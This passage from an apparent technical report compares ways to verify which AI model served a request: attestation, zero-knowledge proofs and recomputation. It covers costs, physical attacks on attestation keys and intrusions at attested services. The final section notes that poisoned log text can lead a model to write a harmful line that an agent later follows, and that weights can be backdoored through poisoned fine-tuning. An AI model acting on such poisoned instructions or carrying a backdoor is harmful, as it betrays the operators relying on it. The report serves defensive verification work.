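2. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. That software can then hash the model's weights. The resulting hashes are called the measurement.
3. The customer sends a random number, and the hardware signs it together with the measurement.
4. The customer, or a checking service, compares the measurement with an expected value.
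5. If the two match, the customer sends its data.

In symbols, the signed report is

report = Sign(k, m ‖ n ‖ c)

where k is the chip's private key, m is the measurement, n is the customer's random number and ‖ means joining texts together. The random number stops a provider from reusing an old report. The last item, c, is a fingerprint of the key that encrypts the customer's connection. Without it, a dishonest router could fetch a genuine report from an honest machine and then send the invoice somewhere else. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026), a press release for a cloud product, describes this safeguard. The product also has Intel check the report, so the customer doesn't have to rely on the company that hosts the machine.

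NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that attestation typically happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests. But a startup measurement describes what the machine loaded, and may not reveal what an intruder did to it later.

### Who publishes the expected value

The comparison in the fourth step is useless unless the customer knows the expected values. Chip makers can publish reference values for their own firmware. The company that builds the serving software has to publish its hash, preferably with the source code, so that outsiders can rebuild the program and get the same hash. Only the model's developer can say which weight files belong to the name GPT-5.5. Cai and colleagues conclude that attestation needs open-source serving software and a way to distribute model hashes.

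Verification is technically possible with closed weights, because a developer can publish the weights' hash without publishing the weights. The approved software hashes the weights as it loads them and stops if the result doesn't match the published hash. According to *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), the company Tinfoil already ties the weights to the attested measurement in a similar way.

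Developers can also keep the weights encrypted until the machine passes attestation. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a key broker that releases the decryption key only after this check. This protects the developer from whoever runs the machines, but the customer still needs the published hash to know which model the key decrypts.

For a closed model, a matching hash shows only that the server loaded a particular file. If an independent auditor has tested that file, the operator knows the audit applies to the model it is using. If nobody outside the provider has seen the file, the operator learns only whether it has changed. Even that would have helped when the share of unsafe answers rose from 2% to 6% overnight, because an unchanged hash would have ruled out new weights and, if it also covered the filters and routing, most other changes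 behind the endpoint.

### The effect on speed

Attestation reduces a busy server's throughput only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports throughput losses of 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on an H100 and lost 15% of throughput with one request at a time, but less than 3% with 64 at once. The wait for the first token grew by 9% and 16%, respectively.

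*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that the newer B200 lost 1% to 3% of its speed with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and NVIDIA, which claims up to 98% of normal speed, sells the chips, so both have a commercial interest in low figures for lost speed. But the academic results on the H100 are similar, so speed is probably not what keeps providers from offering attestation.

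### Physical attacks

Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign a false measurement, and the provider usually has physical access to the chips, in its own building or a rented one. In October 2025, a research team published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device inserted between a server's processor and its memory. The team recovered attestation keys from an Intel machine and used them to forge reports. Intel and AMD replied that these protections are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. The H100's threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

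This is a reasonable limit for a chip maker to set, but it matters a lot to the invoice operator. Attestation is much better evidence against a remote intruder, or a reseller that rents space in someone else's data centre, than against a provider that can open its own servers.

### Services on sale in late 2026

Several smaller companies sell attested inference, including Phala, NEAR AI, Venice, Chutes and Tinfoil. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a signed receipt for every response, which the customer can check against an attestation. Agar's *Private AI inference* says Chutes offers hardware-attested computing with optional encryption all the way to the model. The attested models Phala lists have open weights.

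Phala also resells GPT-5.5, a closed model. Its page *OpenAI: GPT-5.5* lists a "gateway report" as the attestation. An attested gateway can show that Phala's software forwarded a request, but not what OpenAI's servers did with it. The page uses the phrase "attested upstream" without explaining it, and the phrase is not evidence that OpenAI attests the model.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25, 2026, that a small group of business customers was testing Private Inference, an OpenAI service that processes encrypted requests in attested environments. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the service is in alpha and has no general release date. OpenAI had not disclosed how the service works, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, so it is unclear whether a customer could check the weights or only the privacy of the data.

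The other large companies have not got much further with outside customers.

- Anthropic has published a design, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, which covers both users' data and model weights. *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that it came without an implementation anyone could deploy.
- Google runs an attested service called Private AI Compute, but *OpenPcc* considers its guarantees hard to verify because the code is closed.
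- Apple's Private Cloud Compute serves Apple Intelligence. It now runs a model derived from Google's Gemini, according to gonioai's *OpenAI files confidential S-1, lays out 'benefit everyone' pitch* (2026), a news digest. That may be the closest anyone has come to attesting a leading closed model, but it is built for Apple's own features.
- Cohere, which develops its own models, added confidential computing to its Model Vault product in September. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to open the serving software to auditors.

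None of these sources describes a generally available service that lets customers verify the weights of a leading closed model. The invoice operator could get attested inference by the end of 2026, but it would probably have to switch to an open model first.

### Two break-ins in November

Attested services can still run badly protected software. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a recent intrusion at Phala, in which someone got in through a monitoring dashboard and reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protections. OpenRouter, which had been sending Phala most of its traffic, stopped doing so, though Phala's page still presents it as a live customer. Six months earlier, *Is private inference real yet?* had warned that all of Phala's own model servers started from development software that gave the operator a remote login.

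NEAR AI's protected machines ran SGLang, a common program for serving models. One of its administrative routes, meant for updating the weights, could run incoming data as code, and NEAR AI had never set the administrative password. A second bug exposed the administrative routes to outsiders, and between November 6 and 8 an attacker ran malicious code. The hardware worked as designed, because the faulty program was the one NEAR AI had approved.

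Teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had flagged the missing password in a review published in August but missed the other two steps of the attack. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software these services run on. Publishing source code lets outsiders look for such faults, but someone has to pay for the time this takes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

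A cryptographic proof can show which model ran without relying on the hardware. The provider first commits to the weights by publishing a single hash, such as the root of a Merkle tree. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced that output from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof against the hash without having the weights. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret, because it reveals only that the claim is true.

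Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. Take a table with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4) and the input (5, 6). The correct output is (16, 39), because 2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 16 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39. To check this, the customer picks two random numbers, say 7 and 2, and uses them to combine the rows:

7 × (2, 1) + 2 × (3, 4) = (20, 15)

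Multiplying the combined row by the input gives 20 × 5 + 15 × 6 = 190. Combining the claimed outputs in the same way gives 7 × 16 + 2 × 39 = 190, so the answer passes. If the server had claimed 40 instead of 39, the second total would have been 192. With a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the full calculation takes a million multiplications, but the check takes about 2,000 once the customer has the combined row.

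The server must not have the random numbers before it answers. If it had 7 and 2 in advance, it could return (18, 32), which is wrong in both places but also gives 190. Practical proof systems generate the numbers by hashing what the prover has already committed to. They also use much larger numbers and have to cover every rounding step and every choice of token.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives the newest proving times, from November. The table compares Sable with two earlier systems, zkLLM and FlashProve. Anthropic tested FlashProve, its own system, on an open version of Llama 4, not Claude. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and FlashProve's times come from *Maverick* (2026).

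| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 s | 2.4 s | 183 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 401 billion parameters | One next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 s | About 21 s | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | A whole sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | 134.8 MiB | No |

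The rows are not directly comparable, because the systems prove different things. FlashProve is much faster per request when it handles 24 requests at a time. At the 111 tokens per second that Solberg quotes, a batch would take about 220 seconds, or about nine seconds per request. But FlashProve normally proves only one token, doesn't check random sampling, and would accept a reply that the provider had cut short. Llama 4 also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

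Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in Solberg's own serving software, and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If each of the invoice operator's 600 daily sessions fitted into one such sequence, the proofs would cost about $38 a day, occupy one GPU for more than 15 hours and fill 79 GiB of storage. Real agent sessions call the model several times, so they would cost more to prove. The operator might save money by proving only the nightly revision, but the longest sequence Solberg tested, 16,384 tokens, would leave room for about 500 tokens from each of the 30 traces.

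Sable also can't keep a closed model's weights secret. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them, and the operator's traffic would reach that number in just over a month. The proof applies to a version of the model that does all its arithmetic in whole numbers, so the provider would have to serve that version for the proof to mean anything. For Qwen2.5-32B, that version picks the same most likely token as the usual one in 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number version scored within 1.6 points of the usual one on a general-knowledge exam, so the loss of quality may be small.

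Progress has been quick. Attestable, a start-up, announced in August that it could prove 53 tokens per second with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, although it labels its results alpha and nobody seems to have reproduced them. The claim isn't outlandish, since Sable proves about 44 tokens per second for a model of similar size. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove the output of models as commercial services run them, with ordinary arithmetic and secret system prompts. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and part of the argument that the proof hides the weights is unfinished.

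### Repeating part of the work

Someone with a copy of the model can check an answer by running the model on it. This usually takes less computing time than generating the answer did, because the checker already has the text and can process many tokens at once.

In a scheme called TOPLOC, the provider stores a compact hash of some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates. The checker runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations with the hash, allowing for small rounding differences.

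Token-DiFR needs only the text and the random seed. At each position, the checker adds the same random noise that the provider should have used to the model's score for every possible token, and sees which token comes out on top. It then calculates

δ = z(checker's token) − z(provider's token)

where z is a token's score with the noise added. If "hold" scores 3.2 and "pay" scores 3.1, a provider that returned "pay" gets a δ of only 0.1, which rounding could explain. A token that scores −2 would give 5.2, and a run of such gaps would suggest a different model or different settings. In *DiFR*, the method detected every misconfiguration tested on Llama 3.1 8B within a few thousand tokens.

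Both methods require the weights, so a customer can't use them on a closed model. An auditor with access to the weights could, if the company agreed and the customer trusted the auditor. The auditor would only need to check a random sample of answers. If a provider used the wrong model for 20% of its answers, a sample of ten would include at least one answer from the wrong model 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The provider must not know in advance which answers the auditor will choose.

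Two newer schemes avoid giving the customer the whole model. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the provider commits to all of a run's activations in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a small path through them, which the customer checks in 12 milliseconds. But each check reveals a few of the weights and can miss a fault outside that path. *Maverick* lets a customer check Llama 4 while storing 3.3 GB of data instead of about 400 GB of weights, with no extra work for the server. Some of that data is random combinations of the weights, like the combined row above, so someone with the weights presumably has to help prepare it.

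| Method | What the customer learns | Whom the customer must still trust | Cost | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which software and weights the machine loaded | The chip makers, the people with access to the machine, and the authors of the approved software | About 1% to 8% of throughput on a busy, well-configured server | Possible if the developer publishes a hash of the weights |
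| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed weights gave this output for this prompt | The proving system's mathematics and code, and whoever published the hash | 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, in the newest system | Possible in principle; FlashProve hides the weights but had only an open model to prove |
| Recomputation | Whether the checked answers fit the model | Whoever has the weights and does the checking | Roughly another run of the model for each answer checked | Only through an auditor with the weights |

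For most operators, attestation is the only one of these that looks affordable for every request.

### When the proof is valid and the answer is wrong

An attested optimizer call would let the invoice operator verify which model wrote a revision, which its signed records can't show. It would also stop a router from adding a sentence to the skill on the way back, as long as the encrypted connection ended inside the attested machine.

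Proof of which model ran wouldn't stop the attacks on the log, because the poisoned text is part of the prompt. A genuine optimizer model can write the harmful line, which a genuine agent model can later follow. Even a stronger guarantee that the model followed its prompt exactly wouldn't help when an attacker wrote part of that prompt.

The approved weights may also contain a backdoor, which a matching hash wouldn't reveal. A zero-knowledge proof would only confirm that the backdoored model produced the answer. An operator could even introduce the backdoor by fine-tuning an open model on a poisoned log, and then publish the hash of the result.

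An approved program can also malfunction. The compiler bug that sometimes made Claude drop the most probable token could have run under a valid attestation. A changed measurement would at least have given customers a date when something behind the endpoint changed, which they could have compared with the day their complaints began.
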